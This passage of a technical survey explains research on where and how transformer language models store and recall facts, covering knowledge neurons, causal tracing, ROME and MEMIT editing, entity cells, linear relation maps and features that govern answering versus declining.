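Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen by activation alone changed it by less than 2%. Dai and colleagues also rewrote the knowledge neurons' output weights, subtracting the old answer's vector and adding eight times the new one's. The new answer became the model's top choice in 34% of cases, compared with none when they rewrote random neurons. The knowledge neurons clearly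 influence recall, but they cannot be the only place that holds the fact, because the right answer kept about 70% of its probability on average even with all of them set to zero.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same procedure to grammar. English requires "those horses", not "that horses". They found one neuron in BERT associated with "this" and "that", and another with "these" and "those". Suppressing these neurons shifted the probabilities of the words, much as suppressing knowledge neurons does for facts. They also found that suppressing knowledge neurons seldom changed which answer the model ranked first. They concluded that MLP layers store patterns of word use, which they do not call knowledge.

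Part of this disagreement is about the word "knowledge". A table can have one entry that links a plural noun to "those" and another that links Ireland's capital to Dublin, and both would be stored associations. The experiment does show that influential neurons are not unique to facts, since the same procedure also finds a handful of them for a rule of grammar.

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) posed a more direct challenge by repeating the procedure on the last MLP layer of the 12-layer GPT-2 Small. Balogh took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each of 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons appeared in the lists for at least 16 of the prompts, although prompts about Paris and Jupiter should have produced different lists if these neurons stored facts. Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points, with increases for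 17 of the 20 prompts.

Balogh's explanation is that many of these neurons promote common words such as "the" and "in", so removing the neurons exposes an answer that earlier layers have already added to the residual stream. Balogh calls this function routing, meaning that the neurons help control how the layer adjusts an existing prediction. The layer's other 3,000 or so neurons did not seem to hold many facts either. Their combined output ranked the right answer among its top ten tokens for only 18 of 160 factual prompts, and for none of the 15 about capital cities.

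This is good evidence that a high score measures influence rather than storage, at least in that layer. It does not show that MLP layers in general hold no facts. A model has usually computed its answer by the last layer, and Balogh found no comparable routing structure in any of the 11 earlier layers. Balogh also leaves open whether the neurons that Dai and colleagues found in BERT store facts or route them.

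### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, approached the problem by damaging the input and testing which parts of the network could repair the answer. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching, which means copying an internal activation from one run of a model into another. It uses three runs:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record every internal activation. The model answers "Seattle".
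2. Run the same prompt again, but add random noise to the vectors for the tokens of "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the subject is, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation, at one token and one layer, to its value from the first run. Let the rest of the computation continue as normal.

The effect of the restored activation is

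effect = P(Seattle | noise, one activation restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

Meng and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject, around layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. When they restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately, the effect at that token peaked at 6.6 points for MLP layers and 1.6 for attention layers. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

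Meng and colleagues also tested whether the model's answer depends on what the middle MLP layers compute, or whether those layers only pass information along. They restored the residual stream at a low layer but held the later MLP layers at that token to their outputs from the noisy run. The restored vector then lost its effect. Restoring the stream at a layer above the middle MLP layers still worked. When they held the attention layers to their noisy outputs instead, they saw no such difference. The middle MLP layers therefore compute something from the name that the answer depends on.

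They proposed that these layers recall properties of the subject, and that attention layers later copy the relevant information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact, and that the outputs of several such layers add up.

Causal tracing has two limits as a way of finding stored facts. The noise removes all the model's information about the subject, including which landmark it is, so a layer that identifies "Space Needle" as a particular tower could have a large effect even if a later layer supplied the city. The method also tends to pick out a range of layers instead of a single one. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) explains that researchers usually restore several adjacent layers together, with five as its own default and ten in one example.

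### Writing a fact into one layer

Meng and colleagues then tried to change facts in the layers that tracing had pointed to. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix of an MLP layer, W₂, as a linear associative memory. The key is the list of neuron activations that W₂ receives, and the value is the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

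1. Find the key. Run the model on the subject's name after each of 50 short random texts, and average the neuron activations at the last token of the name. This gives a key k*.
2. Find the value. Search for a vector v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty discourages vectors that change how the model completes "The Space Needle is a".
3. Change W₂ so that k* produces exactly v*, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

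The key depends only on the subject, so the value has to carry both the relation and the attribute. The third step has an exact solution:

W₂′ = W₂ + (v* − W₂k*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The matrix C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia, summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. For the key k*, the layer's output shifts by v* − W₂k* and becomes v*. For any other key k, the output shifts by that amount multiplied by (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*.

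For example, suppose k* is (1, 1) and another subject's key is (1, 0). If C weighted both directions equally, the edit would move the other subject's output by half the full change. If ordinary keys give the first direction 100 times as much weight in C as the second, the fraction drops to about 1%. The edit therefore writes the new fact mainly in directions that other keys rarely use. The edit's name comes from the form of the change, a single column vector multiplied by a single row vector, which is also how the linear memory adds one entry.

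To test the edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. They measured how often the false answer became more probable than the true one, both on the edited prompt and on rephrased versions. They also checked whether similar subjects kept their true answers. The results for GPT-2 XL were:

| Method | False answer preferred | Same, on rephrased prompts | Similar subjects unaffected |
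|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22% | 25% | 78% |
| Ordinary training on the new fact, one layer | 100% | 88% | 40% |
| The same, with limits on weight changes | 99% | 49% | 70% |
| Knowledge neurons | 29% | 28% | 73% |
| ROME | 100% | 96% | 75% |

Only ROME did well on all three measures. After the edit about Curie, the model responded to a prompt that did not mention his field by crediting him with inventing the first vaccine, and it still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as it had before. Editing knowledge neurons hardly worked in this model. ROME's edits carried over to new wordings best when they were made at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18, close to the region that tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts were stored in that region.

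The second step of ROME weakens that conclusion. It searches for any vector that makes the model give the new answer, without looking for the old fact. A successful edit therefore shows that the layer is a good place to insert a fact, but the original fact could be stored elsewhere.

ROME changes one fact at a time, while its successor, MEMIT, spreads changes over several layers and can insert many facts at once. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that MEMIT handles about 100 times as many edits as other methods, and that mixing two kinds of fact does not make editing harder. With the settings in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024), MEMIT changes layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and takes about nine hours to make 10,000 edits.

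Ten thousand edits use very little of those layers' capacity. CounterFact has 749 different answers, so each edit carries at most about 9.6 bits, and all ten thousand carry at most about 96,000 bits. The W₂ matrices of six GPT-J layers contain about 400 million weights, enough for about 800 million bits at the rate of 2 bits per parameter measured for trained models.

Successive edits to a model interfere with facts it already stores. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied ROME and MEMIT repeatedly to GPT-J. Both methods made the model's answers about subjects similar to the edited ones steadily less reliable. ROME inserted every new fact until the model's memory broke down abruptly. With MEMIT, the model declined more gradually, but some edits failed.

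### Edits succeed where tracing does not find the fact

If an edit worked by replacing a stored fact, it should work best in the layer that holds the fact. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure the effect of restoring the MLP outputs around a given layer. They then used ROME to edit the fact at that layer, and scored the edit by

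success = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

where P is the probability of the new, false answer.

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to change, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, but editing still worked. ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last.

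Success rates this high leave little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got the same result when they scored edits on rephrased prompts and on similar subjects, and when they used other editing methods. When they tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident in it, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained. It helped most clearly when the edit had to restore the right answer to a prompt with a noisy subject, which is almost the same task as tracing. Even then, they did better by ignoring the tracing results and always editing an early or middle layer.

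One possible explanation is that an edit outweighs the old fact without removing it. Suppose four layers each add 1 to the score of "Paris" as the capital of France, and an edit to a fifth layer adds 10 to the score of "Lyon". The model now answers "Lyon", 10 to 4, although the weights that supported "Paris" are unchanged.

Hase and colleagues suggest that ROME may override information from 5 or 10 other layers in this way, but they did not test the idea directly. They also point out that where a fact enters the network should matter, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, yet edits succeed across a wide range of layers.

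Hase and colleagues still see some value in causal tracing, which correctly indicated that the last token of the subject is the best position to edit. In their view, tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact during a run, whereas editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. The success of one method therefore does not confirm the conclusions of the other.

ROME's edits also change less than a change of belief would. Niu and colleagues found that the edits often fail when a prompt reverses the fact or replaces a word with a synonym. For example, a model edited to complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" may not complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada".

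### Neurons for single entities

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, revived the idea that single neurons matter, but looked for neurons tied to an entity instead of a fact. They call them entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person. For each of 200 well-known people, places and other entities, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. After adjusting for each neuron's usual activity on unrelated text, they ranked the neurons by

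score = (mean activation)² / (standard deviation across prompts)

A neuron scores highly if it responds to an entity's name strongly and by about the same amount in every prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the highest-scoring neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of the entities.

They then suppressed these neurons. The top neuron for Barack Obama is in layer 2. When they multiplied its activation by −3, a measure of the model's recall about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while the same measure for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Across the 200 entities, 131 neurons passed their test for a loss of recall specific to the right entity. But multiplying by a negative number both removes a neuron's contribution and adds a vector pointing the opposite way, which could damage recall even if the model could recall the facts without the neuron. The experiment therefore shows that the neuron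 strongly and selectively influences recall, but not that recall depends on it.

Yona and colleagues also tried the reverse. They replaced the name in a question with "X", set the vector at that token to an average over many entities, and then turned on one entity's neuron. They tested this on 109 questions that the model could answer when the name was included. The correct answer was among the model's top five tokens 63% of the time with the right neuron, compared with 2% with another entity's neuron. They chose the strength of the activation separately for each entity, at up to 200 times the normal difference from the average, so the 63% may be an overestimate.

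Misspellings of "Barack Obama" usually led to the same neuron as the correct spelling, and so did "Paris" written in other scripts. This suggests that the neurons respond to the entity and not just to a particular string of letters. Some neurons are less specific, though. Madrid shares its neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, Troy with Helen of Troy, and Japan with the Empire of Japan. Each pair ends in the same word, so these neurons may be responding largely to that word.

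The results were much weaker in other model families:

| Model | Neurons that passed the suppression test (of 200) | Of those, entities that passed the injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Even in Qwen2.5-7B, an entity cell is not a stored fact. The same neuron, whose output weights are a single vector, affects what the model recalls about Obama's wife, birthplace and career. Yona and colleagues suggest that it gives access to facts stored elsewhere in the network, as an index entry in a book points to a page.

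### Several layers, and often a second route

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) measured how many layers a name has to pass through before the model can give the right answer. They used 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers).

For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the researchers first found the earliest layer after which the vectors at the name needed no more processing. They did this by copying the vectors from one layer into all later layers and checking whether the model still answered "German". On average, processing could stop at about layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen, counting from zero.

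Hochman and colleagues then looked for layers that Merkel's name could skip. They ran a second prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, and used its activations to fill in the skipped layers. If the model still answered "German", those layers were not supplying anything essential about Merkel. The search started from the bottom layer and skipped as many layers as possible at each step. In their illustration, the name needs to pass through only layers 4 and 8. They call the remaining layers a minimal computation path.

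| Measurement | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length, counting the initial token vectors as a layer | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33% | 79% |
| Facts with a different second path | 80% | 83% |
| Average length of the second path | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Average layer where the second path ends | 14 | 18 |

To find the second path, the researchers let the search continue to the top of the network. For more than four fifths of the facts across the two models, the search found a different set of layers that also produced the right answer. For about a third of the prompts, joining the start of one path to the end of the other still produced the right answer.

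Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store facts in a distributed and redundant way. Their measurements support a more limited conclusion, because each layer they analyze is a whole transformer block, with both attention and an MLP layer. A necessary block might supply part of the answer, or it might instead combine the tokens "Angela" and "Merkel" or convert the name into a form that a later block can use. Most of the Llama paths skipped no layers, which would also fit a fixed sequence of preparatory steps followed by a lookup in one place.

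The second paths show that later layers can produce the answer when the experiment forces them to, but Hochman and colleagues do not know whether the model normally uses these paths. The depth of the paths also depends on the method. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with earlier vectors for the same name, instead of vectors for Gates, the second paths ended about three or four layers later.

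These results are compatible with the existence of entity cells. A neuron in layer 2 that identifies Obama could be one step on a path that continues through several more layers. The two sets of experiments conflict only with the stronger claim that a single neuron or layer carries out recall by itself.

Path length could also explain why tracing and editing disagree. If a name has to pass through several layers, an edit at any of them could change the answer, whether or not that layer holds the fact. Such an edit would interrupt the process that produces the old answer, whereas in drowning out the edit overpowers that answer.

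### Three claims about location

There is good evidence that MLP layers matter for recall. In GPT-2 XL, restoring MLP outputs repaired far more of the answer than restoring attention outputs at the same token, and blocking the MLP outputs prevented the repair. Changing MLP weights also reliably changes the facts a model recalls. But this evidence doesn't show that MLP layers are the only store. The capacity experiments showed that small transformers can learn to store facts in their attention layers, and Hase and colleagues note that attention layers can also have large tracing effects.

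There is also reasonable support for the claim that early and middle layers matter most, but only as an average, and mainly for what happens at the subject's name:

| Experiment | Model | Position examined | Layers that mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | BERT, 12 layers | the blank to fill in | mostly the top layers |
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, 48 layers | last token of the subject | peak around layer 15 |
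| Hase and colleagues | GPT-J, 28 layers | whichever token had most effect | varied, including 1–3 and 16–20 |
| Yona and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, 28 layers | last token of the name | 0–5 |
| Hochman and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, 32 layers | tokens of the name | complete by about layer 5 |
| Hochman and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, 36 layers | tokens of the name | complete by about layer 8 |

The result for BERT may not be an exception, because Dai and colleagues examined only the position of the blank, where a model assembles its answer, and so could not have detected a lookup at the subject's name. The layers involved also vary widely between facts. Some of the paths that Hochman and colleagues found did not end until layer 15 or even 20.

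The claim that each fact is stored in a single place has the weakest support. Meng and colleagues never made it, and their conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact suggests otherwise. Edits work in many layers, and models can retrieve most facts through a second path. Entity cells come closest to a single place, but they identify a subject rather than store one of its attributes, and the evidence for them is strong in only one model family. To establish the claim for a particular fact, researchers would have to remove that fact by changing one small part of the network, then show that the model couldn't recover it through any wording of the question or any other path.

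Even if a fact is not stored in a single place, some layers on a path may hold no part of it. Some may only identify which entity a name refers to, and others may only move the result to where the model uses it. These layers would belong to the retrieval procedure, not to the table of facts. Path lengths count both storage and retrieval layers, so separating the two requires knowing what each step of recall does.

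## The steps by which a model recalls a fact

To complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German", a model has to combine information from several positions. "Angela" alone could refer to many people, and "mother tongue" rules out "Berlin" and "chancellor" as answers. The model makes its prediction at the last token, "is", whose starting vector contains nothing about Merkel or languages. Since only attention layers move information between positions, researchers can block attention at chosen layers to find out at which layers that information has to reach the last token.

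Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used this method on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They included only prompts that the model completed correctly. Their results point to three stages:

1. Early MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the residual stream at the last token of its name.
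2. Attention layers carry the relation to the last position of the prompt.
3. Attention layers further up bring the matching attribute from the name to the last position.

Each attention layer consists of many attention heads that run in parallel. A head assigns a weight to every position up to the current one, takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions, transforms the result, and adds it to the residual stream.

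### Building up the entity at its name

A position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions, so the last token of a name is the first place where the whole name is available. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found that early attention heads in Google's Gemma 2 models merge the name's tokens there. Geva and colleagues let the end of the prompt attend to only one of the name's tokens. GPT-2 XL usually still made the same prediction when that was the last token, but the probability of the right answer typically fell by 50% to 100% when it was a different one.

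The researchers multiplied the entity representation by the model's final matrix to see what it contains. For the American football player Joe Montana, the top-scoring tokens in GPT-J included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". They also counted how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. The share came close to 50% in the upper layers. It was only 4% in GPT-2 XL and 12% in GPT-J for the average of the name's starting vectors, so the layers in between must add most of these associations.

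The MLP layers add most of the subject-related words to the vector at the last token of the subject's name. When Geva and colleagues set the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at that token, the share of related words in GPT-2 XL fell by about 88%. Doing the same to attention layers lowered it by less than 30%. The measure counts any word that often occurs near the subject, so it shows that the vector gains related vocabulary, not that it holds each fact as a separate entry.

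In "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", the name comes before the relation, so the model has to build its representation of Merkel before the prompt specifies which attribute is needed. It therefore makes sense to add many attributes at once. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the model could in principle add only her language. Geva and colleagues found that information about the subject reached the end of the prompt in the same range of layers with both word orders.

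The role of the early MLP layers varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that blocking them caused the largest loss of recall in most GPT models and in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama 3.2 3B and most Qwen models, blocking early attention layers reduced recall more. Those models may store facts in attention layers, but blocking early attention also prevents "Angela" and "Merkel" from combining, which would reduce recall wherever the facts are stored.

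### The relation arrives before the answer

Geva and colleagues next blocked attention from the last position to different parts of the prompt, over 9 adjacent layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and 5 in GPT-J. Blocking the words that express the relation, meaning all those outside the name, lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking the name lowered it by up to 60%, and this effect peaked in later layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information from the name does.

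These percentages are partly inflated, because blocking attention to the first token of a prompt is harmful whatever that token is. When Geva and colleagues did not block attention to the first token, the largest drop from blocking the name shrank from 60% to 40%. The drop from blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. The two peaks still appeared in the same order.

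In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) confirmed the order in four newer models by copying the vector at the last position from one prompt into another. For example, if the model is completing "The capital of France is" and answers "French" after receiving the vector from a prompt about the language of France, the vector has changed the relation. If it answers "Tokyo" after receiving the vector from a prompt about the capital of Japan, the vector has changed the entity. The table gives the first layer at which each kind of copy changed the answer in more than 40% of cases.

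| Model | Total layers | Relation changes from layer | Entity changes from layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

With a threshold of 50%, the gap shrinks to between 4 and 10 layers, but the relation still comes first in every model.

Agarwal's most informative test changed both the subject and the relation. The vector came from a prompt about the language of Japan, and the receiving prompt asked for the capital of France. When the vector was copied at a middle layer, the models mostly answered "French", which is wrong for both prompts. The vector could not have contained that answer, so it must have carried the relation "language", which later layers applied to France. At the best layer for each model, this happened in 79% to 86% of cases, while the model gave the other prompt's answer,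 "Japanese", in at most 11%. When the vector was copied at a late layer, "Japanese" became the main answer.

Information about the entity is present at its name long before it reaches the last position. When Agarwal copied the vector at the country's token instead, the answer changed in 90% to 100% of cases in early and middle layers. Copying the vector at the last position in those layers changed the entity in only about 2% of cases. In late layers these results reversed, because the model had already moved the relevant information from the name.

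### Extracting the attribute

By the upper layers, the vector at the last position encodes the relation, and the vector at the name encodes many associations. Geva and colleagues looked for the layers where the answer moves from the name to the last position. They multiplied each attention layer's output at the last position by the final matrix and checked whether the top token was the answer the model went on to give. In GPT-2 XL, it was the answer in at least one attention layer for 68% of the prompts, compared with 31% for MLP layers. When they blocked attention to the name, the figure for attention layers fell to 30%.

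The heads can extract an answer that isn't the strongest association in the entity representation. The eventual answer ranked about 1,000th on average among roughly 50,000 tokens in that representation, but first in the attention layer's output. Extraction also depends on the early layers, since feeding the attention layers an earlier version of the name's vectors cut the rate of successful extraction by up to half.

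The relation can affect the choice through the attention weights. A head calculates each weight by comparing a vector computed at the current position with one computed at the position it might read. If the last position contains "mother tongue", some heads can give Merkel's name more weight than they would for "place of birth". *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026), which studies questions about particular years, measured such a shift. Changing the relation changed which heads read from the subject, and the heads most sensitive to the relation helped produce the right answer.

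The outputs of these heads identify the relation quite well. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained a simple classifier to distinguish five relations, with five examples of each. The classifier used the separate contributions of attention heads just before the answer, and it was right 90% to 91% of the time across four models, compared with 20% for guessing. When it used only what the heads had read from the subject's last token, its accuracy fell to about 65%, so most of the rest of the signal must come from other words in the prompt. These results show only that the relation is available, because a classifier can detect information that the model never uses.

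Some neurons also help the model recall facts with a particular relation, regardless of the subject. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off the neurons for one relation made the model worse at recalling facts with that relation, and that switching off more of them affected more facts. But relations share neurons, even when they have little to do with each other, and switching off one relation's neurons sometimes improved answers about another.

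### One linear map for each relation

The path from Merkel's name to the word "German" runs through many attention and MLP layers. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that a single formula can often replace all of it:

attribute ≈ W_r s + b_r

Here s is the entity representation in a middle layer, and the result approximates the final vector from which the model predicts the answer. The matrix W_r and the constant vector b_r depend on the relation r but not on the subject. Suppose one direction in the entity representation of the musician Miles Davis stands for "trumpet" and another for his birthplace. The map for instruments would turn the first direction into a vector that raises the score of "trumpet" and would discard the second. The map for birthplaces would discard the first direction and turn the second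 into a vector that raises the score of his birthplace.

Hernandez and colleagues did not train these maps. They obtained them from the model's own calculations in three steps:

1. Take a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the" and treat the final vector as a function F of the entity representation s. Calculate the matrix of derivatives, which gives the change in each number of F(s) for a small change in each number of s. Near the original vector s₀, F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀), so b = F(s₀) − W s₀.
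2. Repeat this for eight subjects with the same relation, and average the eight matrices and the eight constants.
3. Multiply the averaged matrix by a number greater than 1, because the derivatives underestimate how far the output moves. Hernandez and colleagues choose this number once for each model.

Hernandez and colleagues tested the maps on 47 relations in GPT-J, using only facts that the model recalled correctly. For 48% of the relations, the map gave the same first token as the full model for more than half of the subjects. The maps did worst when the answers were names of people or companies. For the relation between a company and its chief executive, no linear method they tried matched the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J named the chief executives of 69 companies correctly. They suggest that there are too many possible names for the model to encode linearly in one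 layer, so it may use several layers to find the right one.

They also inverted the map to test whether the model uses these directions. To make the model say that Miles Davis played the guitar, they calculated the change to his entity representation that would turn the output for "trumpet" into the output for "guitar", and then let the model continue from the changed vector. For the relations they examined in detail, this worked about as well as substituting the whole representation of an entity that already had the desired attribute, such as the guitarist Cat Stevens. Across relations, the edits succeeded more often where the map predicted the model's answers better (a correlation of 0.84).

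The maps work on subjects outside the eight examples, which suggests that the entity representation holds the attributes and the map only reads them out. But W_r comes from the derivatives of all the later layers, so it also includes any associations stored there, and a matrix of this size could hold millions of facts. However, Hernandez and colleagues found that the maps performed much worse on the subject's starting vector, before the early layers had processed it. The early layers therefore contribute something essential, although part of the difference may be because the last token of a long name does not identify the entity by itself.

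The maps can also recover a fact that the model does not output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, then had it complete the sentence a third time. It gave the true answer 2% of the time. Applying the map for the relation to the last mention of the subject gave the true answer 54% of the time. In these cases the model had already looked up the fact but still repeated the falsehood.

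Linear maps also work for relations other than memorised facts. Xia (2025) found in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* that a matrix alone, without b_r, reproduces many relations between forms of a word. A good linear fit therefore shows that a step of the calculation is simple, but it doesn't show whether the model is recalling a fact or applying a rule.

### Adding up partial answers

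In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) looked at which components of a model push it towards its answer. They mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, an openly available model with 2.8 billion parameters, using 106 prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They split each attention head's effect into the part that came from the subject and the part that came from the relation.

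Some heads read almost only from the subject. They raise "Italy" and "Rome" when the subject is the Colosseum, whatever the question. Other heads read almost only from the relation and raise many countries at once, and the MLP layers at the last position do much the same. An illustration with invented scores shows how these contributions combine:

| Source of the contribution | Italy | Rome | Spain |
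|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that read the subject | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Heads and MLP layers that respond to the relation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The two sources give the right answer only when added together. This fits the model's rankings for the Colosseum prompt, which were "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. A head that extracts "basketball" from Michael Jordan's name did so even when the prompt asked which country he was from.

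Over the whole data set, heads that read the subject supplied 18% of the right answer's score, and heads that read the relation supplied 24%. Mixed heads, which read both, supplied 27%, and MLP layers supplied 30%. These figures leave out several components that lowered the score. MLP layers and heads that read the relation together account for more than half, but they raise the scores of wrong countries about as much as the right one's. They narrow the answer to a country, while the smaller contributions from the subject mostly determine the choice of Italy over Spain.

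*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a small theoretical transformer, with one attention layer and no MLP layers, in which one head for the relation and one for the subject are together enough to return the right attribute.

Simple addition fails when a subject has two attributes of the same type. The composer Frédéric Chopin was born in Poland and died in France. Heads that read only his name could raise the scores of both countries, and heads that read only the relation would raise the scores of all countries, so "Poland" and "France" would score equally on a question about his birth. Some component therefore has to respond to the subject and the relation jointly. A head could do this if its attention to the name depended on the relation. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors* measured this kind of shift in attention.

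Chughtai and colleagues' prompts rarely pose this difficulty because they use clear-cut categories such as sports, countries and cities. The team found similar heads in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and a larger Pythia model, but describes the boundary between mixed heads and the others as somewhat arbitrary. Their results add to the three-stage account. The early layers still build the entity representation, but the final step adds up several partial answers rather than making one precise extraction.

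### Deciding whether to answer

This procedure produces some answer even when the model has no fact to recall. Lindsey and colleagues (2025, in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without presenting it as a question from a user. The model continued with "Pickleball", although it had no stored facts about such a person. This is the expected result if the relation raises the scores of all sports and the name adds very little. When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, the model responded with an apology and a statement that it could find no record of him.

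Ferrando and colleagues looked for the part of the network that makes this distinction. They used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a very long list. The researchers asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

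At the last token of an entity's name, one feature activated almost only on known entities and another almost only on unknown ones. Both features worked for all four entity types. "Michael Jordan" activated the known-entity feature, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-entity feature. The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers.

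They then changed these features in the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing the model's ability to write to that feature's direction made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-entity feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

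The features also act on the extraction step. The heads that extract attributes normally attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even for known entities, which would keep the attribute from reaching the last position. To get these results, Ferrando and colleagues had to make changes about twice the length of the whole residual-stream vector. The experiments therefore show that the features can control refusal and extraction, but not how much they do so in ordinary use.

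Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, because a group of "can't answer" features becomes active whenever a user asks it something. Known-entity features suppress this refusal, and they activate for Michael Jordan's name but not for the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated them for a question about which sport Batkin plays, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. But activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, so the researchers had identified only part of the mechanism.

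The mechanism can fail when a model recognises an entity but does not know the particular fact requested. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several known-entity features were weakly active, and when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Karpathy's name had apparently switched off the refusal even though the model could not recall a paper of his, and the model made a plausible guess based on what it knew of his field.

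A feature tied to the whole question could catch such cases. In a chat version of Gemma, Ferrando and colleagues found a candidate feature that is active just before the answer begins and also responds to phrases such as "remains under investigation". Someone given one right and one wrong answer could use its activation to pick out the wrong one about 73% of the time. *HalluSAE* (2026) links other features to particular kinds of invention, with some active when a model substitutes a wrong number and others when it swaps one entity for another. The autoencoders do not reveal which neurons compute the known-entity feature. *Localising recognition*, a forum post, searches for those neurons.

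### Which steps are shared

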